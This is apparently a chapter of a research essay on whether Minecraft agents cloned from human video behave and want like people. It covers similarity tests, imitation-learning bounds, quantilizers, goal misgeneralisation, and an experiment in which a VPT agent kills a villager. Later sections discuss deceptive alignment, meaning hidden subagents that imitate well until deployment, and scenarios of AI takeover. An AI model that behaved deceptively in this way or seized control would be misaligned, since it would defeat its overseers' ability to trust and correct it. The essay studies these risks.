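Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, replace the judges with a statistical test. They record a player's position at every time step, cut the recordings into short overlapping snippets and shift each snippet so that it starts from the same point. Then they measure the distance between the snippets from people and those from an agent with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

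$$\text{MMD}(X, Y) = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are snippets from people, $y$ and $y'$ are snippets from the agent, and $k$ is a function that increases with the similarity of two snippets. The first two terms give the average similarity within each group, and the third gives the average between the groups. If people and the agent move the same way, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

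A measured distance is never exactly zero, so the test estimates how much distance chance alone would produce. Colbert and Saeedi pool all the snippets, repeatedly draw two samples from the pool and measure the distance between them. Their similarity score is the share of these chance distances that exceed a low-end value of the distance between people and the agent. At the setting used for the figures below, two samples from the same source should score about 90%.

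On the recordings from the Navigation Turing Test, two random halves of the human data scored about 90%, the hybrid agent about 20% and the symbolic agent about 9%. The hybrid's higher score matches the judges' preference for it when they saw the agents side by side. However, it does not match their other result, in which they were better at telling the hybrid from a person than at telling the symbolic agent from a person.

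Colbert and Saeedi then tried the test in their own maze game. A reinforcement learning agent scored 74% against two human players combined, while the two humans scored 70% against each other. By this measure the agent was at least as close to people as one person was to another, again without imitating anyone. Yet over 40 mazes it fell off the platforms about seven times (0.18 per maze), while one human fell about once (0.03 per maze) and the other never fell. Falls barely affect the average scores because they take up so few snippets.

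Devlin and colleagues trained neural networks to act as judges. The best networks identified people and agents correctly 85% of the time, but were poor at predicting which of two agents human judges would find more humanlike. Devlin and colleagues also advise against using such a network as a reward, since an agent could learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of becoming more humanlike.

### What short clips leave out

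In *Navigates Like Me*, clips of the symbolic agent lasted 8 seconds on average and clips of the hybrid agent 15. If an agent did something outrageous about once an hour, a judge who watched six 15-second clips would have roughly a 1-in-40 chance of seeing it. BASALT videos are better because they run for minutes, but they are still short for agents that now play for a whole day. Cloning is also least reliable in rare situations, so short clips are likely to miss the behavior whose resemblance to a human's is most in doubt.

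Clips of calm play also can't show what an agent does under pressure. Nobody attacked the players in the navigation tests, and the BASALT tasks involve no human rivals. An agent that is courteous in calm play could behave differently on a crowded server after another player knocks down its house. Milani and colleagues suggest letting judges intervene, for example by blocking the agent's path. They also note that in an earlier study that put judges inside the game, some players concentrated on the game and others on spotting the bots, which made the judgements unreliable.

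Goals are even harder to judge by watching. In the navigation tests, every player had the same destination, so the clips could differ only in how the player got there. Someone walking up to a parked car looks the same whether they own it or are about to steal it. A longer clip would help only if it included a moment when the two goals called for different actions.

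## What copying human behaviour guarantees in theory

Short clips can't show how often an agent does something rare, but a mathematical argument might put a limit on it. If a policy takes each action exactly as often as its demonstrators do in the same situation, it only does things that they also do. An agent trained by trial and error has no such limit, because it may find a harmful way to earn reward that no person would have tried.

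The argument extends from single actions to whole episodes. The probability of an episode is a product of two kinds of factor:

$$P(\text{episode}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\;\mu(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability of the player's action given everything that has happened so far, and $\mu$ is the probability of the game's response. If the imitator's action probabilities equal the demonstrators' at every step, and the game responds to both in the same way, then each possible episode has the same probability under the imitator as under the demonstrators. For example, if players burn down a neighbour's house in one hour of play out of 10,000, a perfect imitator does so at the same rate.

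Matching human behaviour also limits what the agent can achieve. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says imitation has many of the safety benefits of predicting what people would do, but finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to be more capable than the people it imitates.

Real networks imitate imperfectly. A network that chooses among VPT's thousands of key combinations in the usual way gives each of them at least a tiny probability in every situation. It can therefore take actions that humans never take in that situation, and the guarantee depends on how rarely it does so.

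### An imitator that can ask for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a version of the guarantee for an imitator that starts with no information about its demonstrator and cannot restart after a mistake. The imitator learns from a person who is available to demonstrate when needed, rather than from a fixed set of videos.

The imitator has a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and reweights them by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it gives every action the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates assigns to it. If three leading candidates assign an action probabilities of 44%, 22% and 11%, the imitator takes it with probability 11%. When the candidates disagree, these lowest values add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the leftover probability.

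In the paper's toy example, a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients, who leave if her choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the travel agent for help about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. It also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. Finally, a parameter $\alpha$, which sets how many candidates count as leading, must be smaller than $w$, the true policy's initial weight. Developers would have to estimate $w$, and the paper gives no general method for doing so.

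Let $p$ be the probability that some bad event $B$ happens within $t$ steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let $E$ be the event that the true policy always stays among the leading candidates, which has probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. Then

$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B \cap E) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

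where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. As $p$ shrinks towards zero, so does the bound. Cohen and colleagues concentrate on rare events because people keep the worst outcomes rare. A rise from one in a billion to 1% should therefore worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

But the bound shrinks extremely slowly as $p$ falls, because it depends on the logarithm of $p$. In the restaurant example, if all the candidates start with equal weight, the bound falls below 1 only when $p$ is smaller than about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$, which is a decimal point followed by more than 20 billion billion zeros. The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible without restarts, but the bound is too loose to be useful even for choosing restaurants. In the toy runs, the imitator did far better than the worst case the bound allows, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a tighter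 bound is available.

Asking for help is also harder for a video-pretrained agent. In the theorem, the expected frequency of questions falls towards zero, but the imitator never reaches a point where it can stop asking for good. People who uploaded Minecraft videos years ago are not available to answer. A developer could hire players instead, but the agent takes 20 actions a second, so they would have to give each answer within 50 milliseconds unless the game could pause. VPT has no way to ask and always picks some action, however unfamiliar the screen.

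### How small errors add up

Behavioural cloning trains an agent only on situations its demonstrators got into. Once the agent acts on its own, its mistakes affect what it sees next. A clone that steers slightly too far towards a cliff may get a view of the edge that no player in the footage had, and then it has no example of how to steer back.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations its demonstrators encountered. The first mistake can come at any of $T$ steps, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. If each step costs between 0 and 1, this gives

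$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J(\hat{\pi})$ is the clone's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrators'. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that on some problems the cost really does grow this fast.

For a sense of scale, suppose that an agent playing Minecraft has a 1 in 100,000 chance per action of leaving the range of human behaviour. At 20 actions a second, an hour of play contains 72,000 actions, and the probability of staying within that range throughout is

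$$(1 - 0.00001)^{72{,}000} \approx 0.49.$$

The probability that the agent stays within the range is 24% for two hours and about 1 in 30 million for a whole day. If it never recovered after first leaving the range, it would spend an average of 17 minutes of a one-hour run outside it. To stay within the range for an hour with 99% probability, the agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 7 million.

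These figures assume that the chance of an error is the same at every step. Many departures from human behaviour would be harmless, such as an odd twitch of the camera, but the mathematics no longer limits what happens after a departure, which is a problem for a safety argument. If people commit some act in one hour out of a million, the calculation does not rule out the clone committing it in any of the 51% of hours in which it departs from human behaviour.

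Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The agent acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the agent retrains on all the data so far. If the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the gap between the agent's performance and the demonstrator's grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. Like Cohen and colleagues' method, DAgger needs a person to consult.

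Web video may supply some of the same help by accident. Thousands of players of mixed ability fall into rivers, get lost and climb out of holes, so when an agent makes an ordinary human mistake, its training data probably includes someone recovering from it. The data helps less with mistakes that people don't make. For example, an agent that stops moving for a minute sees a still screen, and players in front of a still screen have often left the room, so copying them means continuing to do nothing. This may partly explain why early VPT clones were idle so much of the time.

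Memory can help too. In robotic control, where errors vary in size, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can double at every step for a policy that sees only the current state. Either committing to $k$ actions at a time or basing each action on earlier states reduces the growth over $H$ steps from $2^H$ to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. Over 20 steps with $k = 10$, the factor falls from about a million to 121. The result holds only if the policy can still predict the demonstrator well from older information.

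Some dependence on the length of the task may be unavoidable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives the informal reason that fitting recorded demonstrations establishes that the clone matches the demonstrator only near the paths the demonstrator took.

### What the footage doesn't show

Even an agent that makes no errors can behave differently from humans if its demonstrators knew something that the video doesn't show. In Cohen and colleagues' work, the imitator and demonstrator choose actions based on the same history. But a player in a web video may also be acting on a plan, a friend's instruction or a memory of last week's game.

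Suppose players on a shared server come across chests that all look alike. Half belong to the player and half to someone else, and players open only their own, so the footage shows them opening 50% of chests. A clone that sees only the screen can match this rate exactly by opening half the chests at random, but half of the chests it opens belong to other people. It therefore steals from one in every four chests it comes across, although the players it copies never steal. It would still get a perfect score on any measure that compares only actions and what is visible on the screen.

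The mistake can also lead to further mistakes. In the footage, only a chest's owner opens it, and owners usually take what they want. Once the clone has opened a stranger's chest, the continuation that best matches the footage is to act like the owner and empty it.

More context would help if it revealed the missing fact, such as the player filling the chest earlier. Instructions could also help, but only if the training data connected them with what players did. Without either, the agent has to guess what the demonstrator was trying to do, and more footage of the same kind would only make it match the players' average behaviour more closely. This does not settle whether the agent has goals of its own.

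### Many people in one policy

A video-pretrained agent learns from thousands of people, and the average of their habits may not describe any of them. Suppose half the players always close gates behind them and the other half never do. A clone with no memory of earlier gates closes each one with probability one half. Over ten gates, it closes all or none of them, as a real player would, in only one of 512 attempts on average, even though it closes the same share of gates overall as the players do.

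A perfect clone with a long enough memory wouldn't have this problem. Its action at the first gate would show which kind of player it was imitating, and it would continue in the same way. In effect, it would imitate one player drawn at random from the crowd in each episode. VPT's memory is only six seconds long, so it would probably lose track of most habits that show up less often than every few seconds.

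An agent that mixes habits from different players can be dangerous even when each player's own habits are safe together. One player might keep explosives in the house but never light a fire indoors, while another might have a fireplace but store explosives far away. An agent that kept explosives in the house and also used a fireplace would blow up the house, even though each of its steps looked like something a person does.

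### Quantilizers

An agent that only imitates people is limited to human performance, while nothing limits how strangely an agent that maximises a score may behave. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and samples from the top fraction $q$ in proportion to their base probabilities. With a human base distribution and $q = 0.1$, it samples from the best-scoring 10% of what a person would do.

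This gives a safety bound in one line. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution $D$, so for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

If people choose a disastrous plan once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses one at most once in 100. This bound holds even if nobody has listed the disasters in advance. It is also stricter than a KL penalty, which discourages average divergence but does not cap the probability of each action.

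The factor of $1/q$ multiplies with each decision if the agent quantilizes every decision separately. With $q = 0.1$, a sequence of ten actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely as it was among people, and an hour of Minecraft involves 72,000 decisions. A usable quantilizer would therefore have to choose among whole episodes.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, built quantilizers from recordings of people playing three simple games, ranking the recordings by score and cloning only the best. The scores were deliberately flawed. In one game, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned points for leaning forwards, and a reinforcement learner fell over to collect them. Quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners on the true objective in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping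 game, at $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

Carey also shows that the quantilizer's theoretical guarantee requires an upper limit on how far a recording's true value can exceed its score. Without that limit, a few wonderful recordings with low scores could offset some terrible ones with high scores. The demonstrators would then look fine on average, but the quantilizer would copy only the terrible recordings. Plain imitation keeps its guarantee in this case because it copies both kinds.

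After OpenAI announced VPT, an online commenter asked whether its approximation of human play could be used for quantilizer experiments. Minecraft suits such experiments because it is easy to restart. Researchers could have VPT play thousands of episodes, score each one on a task and choose at random from the top 10%. That would test selection among finished episodes, but a practical agent would also need a policy that produces such episodes directly. A commenter on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

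The experiment would also have to deal with VPT's own errors, because the factor $1/q$ applies to them too. If 1% of VPT's episodes contained something no human player would do, and those episodes scored well by exploiting a bug, they could make up the entire top 1%. At the error rate in the hour-long example, about half of all episodes would contain such behaviour, so even a quantilizer that kept the top half could be choosing only from those episodes.

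## Whether behaving like a human implies humanlike goals

People often infer one another's goals from behaviour. Someone who sees a neighbour water her garden every evening concludes that she wants the plants to live, and expects her to shade them in a heatwave. This usually works because the observer and the neighbour have similar minds. A cloned agent may have only its actions in common with people. Training corrects differences between the agent's actions and those in the footage, without checking what produced the agent's actions.

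Matching how often people take each action constrains what an agent does in situations like those in the footage. The agent's goals matter most in situations unlike the footage, where it has no close example to copy.

### Two goals that fit the same footage

Suppose players in a farming game fetch water from a well, and a red flag stands beside the well in every recording. An agent that heads for wells and an agent that heads for red flags would press the same keys in every frame. On a new map where the flag is on a hilltop away from the well, the first agent would go to the well and the second would climb the hill.

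More footage of the same kind wouldn't reveal which goal an agent had learned. Let $G_1$ be the goal of reaching the well, $G_2$ the goal of reaching the flag, and $D$ the recordings. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid D)}{P(G_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G_1)}{P(D \mid G_2)} \cdot \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)} = \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)},$$

because both goals predict the recordings equally well. If the learning method favours the flag by two to one, perhaps because red is easy to detect, the odds are still two to one after a million hours of footage. A few recordings with the flag somewhere else would settle the matter, since the players would walk to the well.

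Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. An agent that climbs the hill is an example, but one that gets lost is not.

The agent may also have no goal in any useful sense. It might just turn until the well is in the middle of the screen and then walk forwards. This would look purposeful, but if a wall were in the way, the agent would keep walking into it, whereas an agent with the goal of fetching water would look for another route.

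### Planners learned from planners

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that copying people could produce a dangerous planner. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well should learn something close to the human planning process, but it is unlikely to learn exactly the right one. A person might plan only for the next few years, or want only a certain amount of something, while the copy plans without either limit. Imitating a player who wants enough food for the winter would then produce an agent that wants as much food as possible, forever. Such an agent would have reason to gather resources and avoid interruption, because both help with almost any large goal.

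Krueger is unsure how much this matters. The copying errors might be harmless, and developers might be able to use models that cannot plan in this way. People may also know things about their situation that the imitator doesn't, and if so, what it learns might be quite different from their planning.

Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans extremely poorly. It would already have stopped acting like any known person in order to gain control, which answers the possible objection that there is no record of how people would use such power.

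As Cohen and Hutter restate it, Krueger's argument is that an imitator may learn "do this optimally" because that is often a simpler idea than "do this as a person would". They reply that the model has to fit all its training data, and that treating people as ordinary humans in most situations and as perfect optimisers in a few would be oddly complicated. They add that people never act optimally in the relevant sense. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper does not take over the world to make sure the paper turns out well, as a perfect optimiser might.

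This is a better answer to the restated argument than to the original, because Krueger's example requires only a small mistake in copying a planner, not a general preference for optimal behaviour. Cohen and Hutter reply that an advanced learning algorithm will correct small mistakes if the correction explains the data better. That works when the data show the limits on human planning. For example, Minecraft players leave ore in the ground, get bored and log off, and an agent that planned without limit would predict all of this badly. But if a limit never affected anyone's actions in the footage, training won't correct an agent that lacks it.

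Baker and colleagues' house-building agent made too many crafting tables, which shows that training on short recordings can fail to preserve a limit found in human behaviour. No hidden planner is needed to explain this. Cohen and Hutter's argument is stronger for broad collections of human behaviour, while Krueger's worry is more plausible for narrow ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, similarly argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter respond that a planning routine must be given a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and that the plan it outputs does nothing until something carries it out. A novelist can work out how a character would rob a bank without robbing one. This defeats the claim that the ability to plan is dangerous by itself, but it is less reassuring about an agent at a keyboard,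 which carries out the plans it imitates. That agent's safety depends on whether those plans have the same aims and limits as a person's.

### Agents hidden inside an imitator

Another possibility is that the imitator contains something that has its own goal and copies people only while that is useful. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment in 2019. Their examples involved agents trained by reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter construct a version for imitation in order to answer it.

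In this version, training could produce either of two networks. One simulates what a person would do and outputs the result. The other contains a "subagent", a part that pursues its own goal and knows it is in training. The subagent expects training to change it if the network imitates people badly, so it has the network imitate them well and waits until deployment to pursue its goal. The two networks would perform equally well on the training footage. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this kind of deception might happen.

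Cohen and Hutter doubt that the subagent would acquire the necessary beliefs. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that later outputs will affect the outside world. None of these beliefs helps it predict what a person does next. It can treat each prediction as a separate problem that ends when it outputs an answer.

They also argue that training would gradually remove the subagent. Its only useful role during training is to approve the output of the part that imitates people, and a fixed "yes" would work just as well. Since training keeps adjusting the whole network to imitate better, it should put the subagent's parameters to other uses. They compare this with a network that learns to name the subjects of pictures and the artists on audio recordings, then gets worse at recognising the artists if its training continues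 with pictures alone.

The argument about beliefs is convincing for an agent like VPT, which sees little except Minecraft and would have trouble learning that it is a neural network in training. It is weaker for an agent built on a language model, which may have been trained on many texts about how developers train and deploy AI. The argument about wear depends on how the network is built, and Cohen and Hutter say it is not conclusive. If the subagent shares most of its parameters with the part that imitates people, training may barely change them. The pressure to change them also weakens as the imitation improves, because fewer errors remain to correct. Cohen and Hutter's replies make deceptive alignment look less likely in a pure imitator, but do not rule it out.

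Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction may require decisions about what to think about, and that whatever part of the predictor makes those decisions might seize control of the world to get more computing power. Cohen and Hutter use similar reasoning to reply that such a subagent would have seen its choices affect only the computation it is part of. A model of the world in which those choices also change things outside that computation would be more complicated and no more accurate. This reply suits behavioural cloning on recorded video particularly well, because the model's predictions don't change the next frame. It no longer applies in the same way once an agent learns from its own play.

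The other two arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer have less to do with video. One comes from a 2022 story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, in which a text imitator comes to see itself as a character in a tale about an AI that takes over the world, and continues the tale. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of their stories wouldn't contain a working plan. This is a good reply for world domination, but wrecking someone's house in Minecraft takes no special knowledge. An agent in a scene typical of vandalism videos could continue the vandalism.

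The other is a 2016 argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who considers it only possibly correct. A very powerful predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and will later insert false predictions to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter say the hypothesis that the data come directly from a world like ours would be simpler. The debate is not fully resolved and depends on which hypothesis is simpler, which nobody has worked out rigorously.

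### The villager under the tree

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) contains the one direct experiment on goal misgeneralisation in a VPT agent. The paper examined the agent's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier frames, while it tried to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent relied mostly on the last three or four frames, along with a few important earlier ones, such as one showing a message that it had made a stone pickaxe. Despite this short memory, it took 3 to 10 minutes when it succeeded, compared with about 20 for a proficient player. Jucys and colleagues think it probably learned to play differently from people.

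The researchers then looked for a scene that would confuse the agent. They knew that image-recognition systems often rely on misleading cues, and that a villager in brown clothes standing under leaves looks a bit like a tree trunk. In ordinary villages, the agent sometimes attacked such villagers but stopped when they ran away. So the researchers replaced a tree's trunk with a villager and held the villager in place with four invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

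The paper does not report how many episodes the 30% death rate is based on. If it was three deaths in ten episodes, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. With 30 deaths in 100, the range would be 21% to 40%. A separate test with two villagers, one on each side, had about 100 runs. The agent went left in about half of them and right in the other half, apart from several in which it ran past both villagers towards real trees and one in which it turned round and went away.

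Jucys and colleagues conclude that the agent mistook the villager for a tree, and call this goal misgeneralisation. Several details support this explanation. In one recording, the agent punched the villager for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above, as it would with a tree. In another, it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, which it normally does after attacking a tree, and found nothing there. An image of what an early layer of the network detected showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree.

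If that is right, the agent may have had the ordinary goal of collecting wood and failed to recognise a villager, much as a hunter might shoot a hiker he mistook for a deer without wanting to kill hikers. But a hunter would normally stop on realising the mistake, whereas the agent could go on for 20 punches. At the very least, it had not learned to tell villagers from trees reliably enough to stop. That doesn't show it wanted to kill villagers, especially since it gave up on those that ran away.

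The experiment also can't show what a model learns from imitation alone, because Jucys and colleagues used a version of VPT that had already been fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. After pretraining, it had practised making a diamond pickaxe for more than 230,000 hours of game time. The pretrained VPT rarely got as far as a crafting table in free play, while the fine-tuned version usually began an episode by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs. It was rewarded for collecting wood, which may have made it much more likely to attack anything that resembled a tree. The paper includes no test of the version trained only on video.

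Jucys and colleagues compare their work to a behavioural biology lab with a single rat. They also briefly tried STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that can follow instructions. When they told it to chop trees while it was near a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. This suggests that such mistakes are not limited to one set of network weights, though STEVE-1 may have inherited them from VPT.

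### Whether motives need to be humanlike

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training. They say a system much more capable than people could take over the world and act on those drives, and the world it liked best would be worth almost nothing to us. One of their analogies is human evolution, in which sexual desire reliably led to children until people invented contraception.

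In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith agrees that AI motives may well be strange, but does not think this alone makes disaster likely. He calls motives humanlike if they are built from human concepts, even if no person has those motives. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have humanlike motives if it understood "paperclip" as we do. An agent could therefore share people's concepts without sharing their goals.

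Carlsmith's main point is that how exact an AI's motives must be depends on what they are needed for. An AI with unlimited power to reshape the world would need almost exactly the right goals, but an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can have less perfect ones, as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The second AI may still be honest whenever it matters, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy. A program that recognises cats in an inhuman way may likewise recognise nearly all of them correctly.

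Carlsmith sees several difficulties with this approach. People will find it harder to predict how a strange motive applies in a new case. An AI that won't lie but still wants some outcome badly enough may find another harmful way to get it. An AI that gives a prohibition too little weight will break it under pressure, and one that gives it too much may be useless. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that current training would probably make such prohibitions a superficial addition to a system that mainly pursues results. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with strange motives to turn down chances to seize power.

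He is right that strange behaviour in some situations does not imply catastrophe in the ones that occur. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, as he presents it, has this gap, but pointing it out doesn't show how reliably any real system will behave. His optimism also rests partly on AI systems that learn human concepts early in training from vast amounts of human content, and that already follow instructions fairly well. VPT takes no instructions, and video of a player who decides not to rob a neighbour may show only someone walking past a house.

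The villager case shows both sides of the disagreement on a small scale. VPT's concept of a tree, if it had one, matched ours well enough to collect wood in many games, and the mismatch became deadly mainly in a scene researchers had built for that purpose. Jucys and colleagues tried a crude prohibition, blocking every attack unless the agent gave it a probability of at least 99%. In this preliminary test, the agent left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe. It then got stuck trying to dig through grass, much as Carlsmith would expect from a prohibition with too much weight.

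### Telling shared goals from shared behaviour

The most direct approach is to make the agent choose between two possible goals. Jucys and colleagues gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and some diamond ore. It usually starts by chopping a tree, but mining the ore had earned it 20 times as much reward in fine-tuning. In two runs, it chose the tree once and the ore once, so the experiment couldn't show which it preferred.

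Such tests need many runs because the agent chooses its actions partly at random, so a single episode can give the wrong idea of how it works. In another test, the agent started with enough logs to make a crafting table. On the first attempt, before the researchers were recording, it picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to find a tree. The researchers needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again, and in most of the others the agent used the logs sensibly.

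Researchers could test what imitation contributed to the villager's death with fairly little computation, by running the video-only and fine-tuned versions of VPT in the same scene. If the true rates were 10% and 30%, about 62 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Jucys and colleagues report roughly 15 minutes of processor time per run, so the test would take about 31 hours. Human players should face the scene too, since some of them might also punch a motionless villager to find out what it was. The video-only agent might rarely approach the tree, so researchers would have to start both versions within reach of it and count their actions there.

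Unfamiliar scenes are most useful when they change one thing at a time. Researchers could remove the leaves, replace the villager with a pig or let the villager walk away. If the agent attacked anything brown under leaves, the explanation would be that it has a faulty idea of a tree. If it followed villagers into the open and kept hitting them, that explanation would be less plausible. To distinguish goals from reflexes, researchers could similarly block the agent's usual way of getting wood and leave another way that people seldom use in the footage.

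*MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) helps with the problem of drawing conclusions from a single agent by providing 140 fine-tuned versions of VPT and over 1,000 checkpoints saved during their training. The randomness in training was varied in controlled ways across the versions, so researchers can measure how much behaviour varies when the training method stays the same. But all the versions start from VPT and are trained to follow instructions, so they can't show how much behaviour would vary if the video pretraining were repeated.

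Looking inside the network could help explain why two agents behave alike. Jucys and colleagues recorded VPT's internal activity in front of a tree and in an empty field, then added three times the difference to its normal activity. The agent punched the air even with no trees around. When they subtracted the difference instead, it ignored a tree in front of it. The change affected punching, but it didn't really give the agent a new goal, because the altered agent could no longer do tasks it had managed before.

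*can we change the goals of a toy rl agent* reports a more direct search for goals in a small agent trained by reinforcement, without human demonstrations, in a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. The researchers trained simple classifiers (probes) to read the agent's current subgoal from its internal activity. When they used what the probes had learned to steer the agent, it did not pursue a different goal, but changing a small set of the network's weights worked better. They concluded that the agent had reflexes they could partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning about goals that they could redirect in the same way. They also found that simpler probes used for comparison did very well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious. A probe can therefore seem to detect an agent's goal when it has only detected the agent's situation.

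## Tests of whether humanlike agents are easier to predict

An agent can have humanlike goals and still be hard to predict, because even a perfect imitator is no easier to predict than the people it copies. Suppose 60% of people turn left at a junction and 40% turn right, with no sign beforehand of which way each person will go. An observer's best guess is always "left", which is correct 60% of the time for both people and a perfect imitator. A machine that always turns left doesn't match the human pattern, but an observer who has seen it turn once can predict its later turns at that junction.

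If an observer guesses one action, the best accuracy they can achieve in situation $s$ is

$$\max_a \pi(a \mid s),$$

the probability of the agent's most likely action. This depends on how concentrated the agent's choices are, not on whether they resemble anyone else's.

Resemblance does help at first. An observer who knows people but has never seen either agent will predict the imitator correctly 60% of the time and the machine 50% of the time. But over two trips through the junction, the observer can expect a total of 1.2 correct guesses for the imitator and 1.5 for the machine. The imitator would keep its advantage if every trip went through a new junction where the machine's earlier turns didn't help predict the next one. So resemblance helps mainly in new situations, when the observer has only their knowledge of people to go on, but cloning is also least reliable in those situations.

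### Chess programs that imitate people

The most precise measurements of agreement between people and their imitators come from chess. Maia, a family of chess programs, learned from recorded moves, not video. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) trained nine versions, each on 12 million online games between players of similar skill. They tested Maia's predictions of people's moves in other games, on about 500,000 positions per skill level. The test excluded the first few moves of each game, which players often memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

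| Program | How it chooses moves | Best agreement with human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Picks the move it considers most likely for a person at a given level | 52.9% |
| Leela | Searches ahead, guided by a network that learned from playing itself | 46.0% |
| Stockfish | Searches ahead, using rules that experts wrote to evaluate positions | 41.1% |

Chess offers more than 30 possible moves per turn on average, so all three programs predicted players' moves far better than chance. Each version of Maia was best at predicting players close to the skill level it had learned from. This was not true of Stockfish when it was weakened by limiting how far it looked ahead, as its stronger versions were usually better at predicting even weak players. A program can therefore lose as often as a beginner while choosing different moves.

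These figures measure how well a program predicts people, whereas the safety argument depends on how well people predict the program. They still allow a rough estimate of that. If players guess that Maia will make the move they would make themselves, they should be right about as often as Maia matches players like them, which is slightly over half the time. The same strategy would work at most 46% of the time for Leela and 41% for Stockfish. Resemblance would therefore raise the accuracy of an observer with no other method by about 7 to 12 percentage points. A strong player might predict Stockfish better by looking for the best move, and anyone with a copy of the program could run it.

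Later programs predict human moves more accurately. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 matched the human move 57.1% of the time on a different set of 884,049 positions. On the same positions, the original Maia scored 51.6%, its successor Maia-2 52.0%, and Allie, the previous best, 55.9%. Maia-3 improved substantially when given the last seven positions as well as the current one, so some human choices that look random depend on what happened earlier in the game. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 43% a better program could predict.

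Knowing a particular player also helps with prediction. According to *Matilda* (2026), training Maia further on one person's games raised its agreement with that person by 4 to 5 points, but only with at least 5,000 of their games. A pedestrian may have comparable experience of a friend, but not of a stranger they meet.

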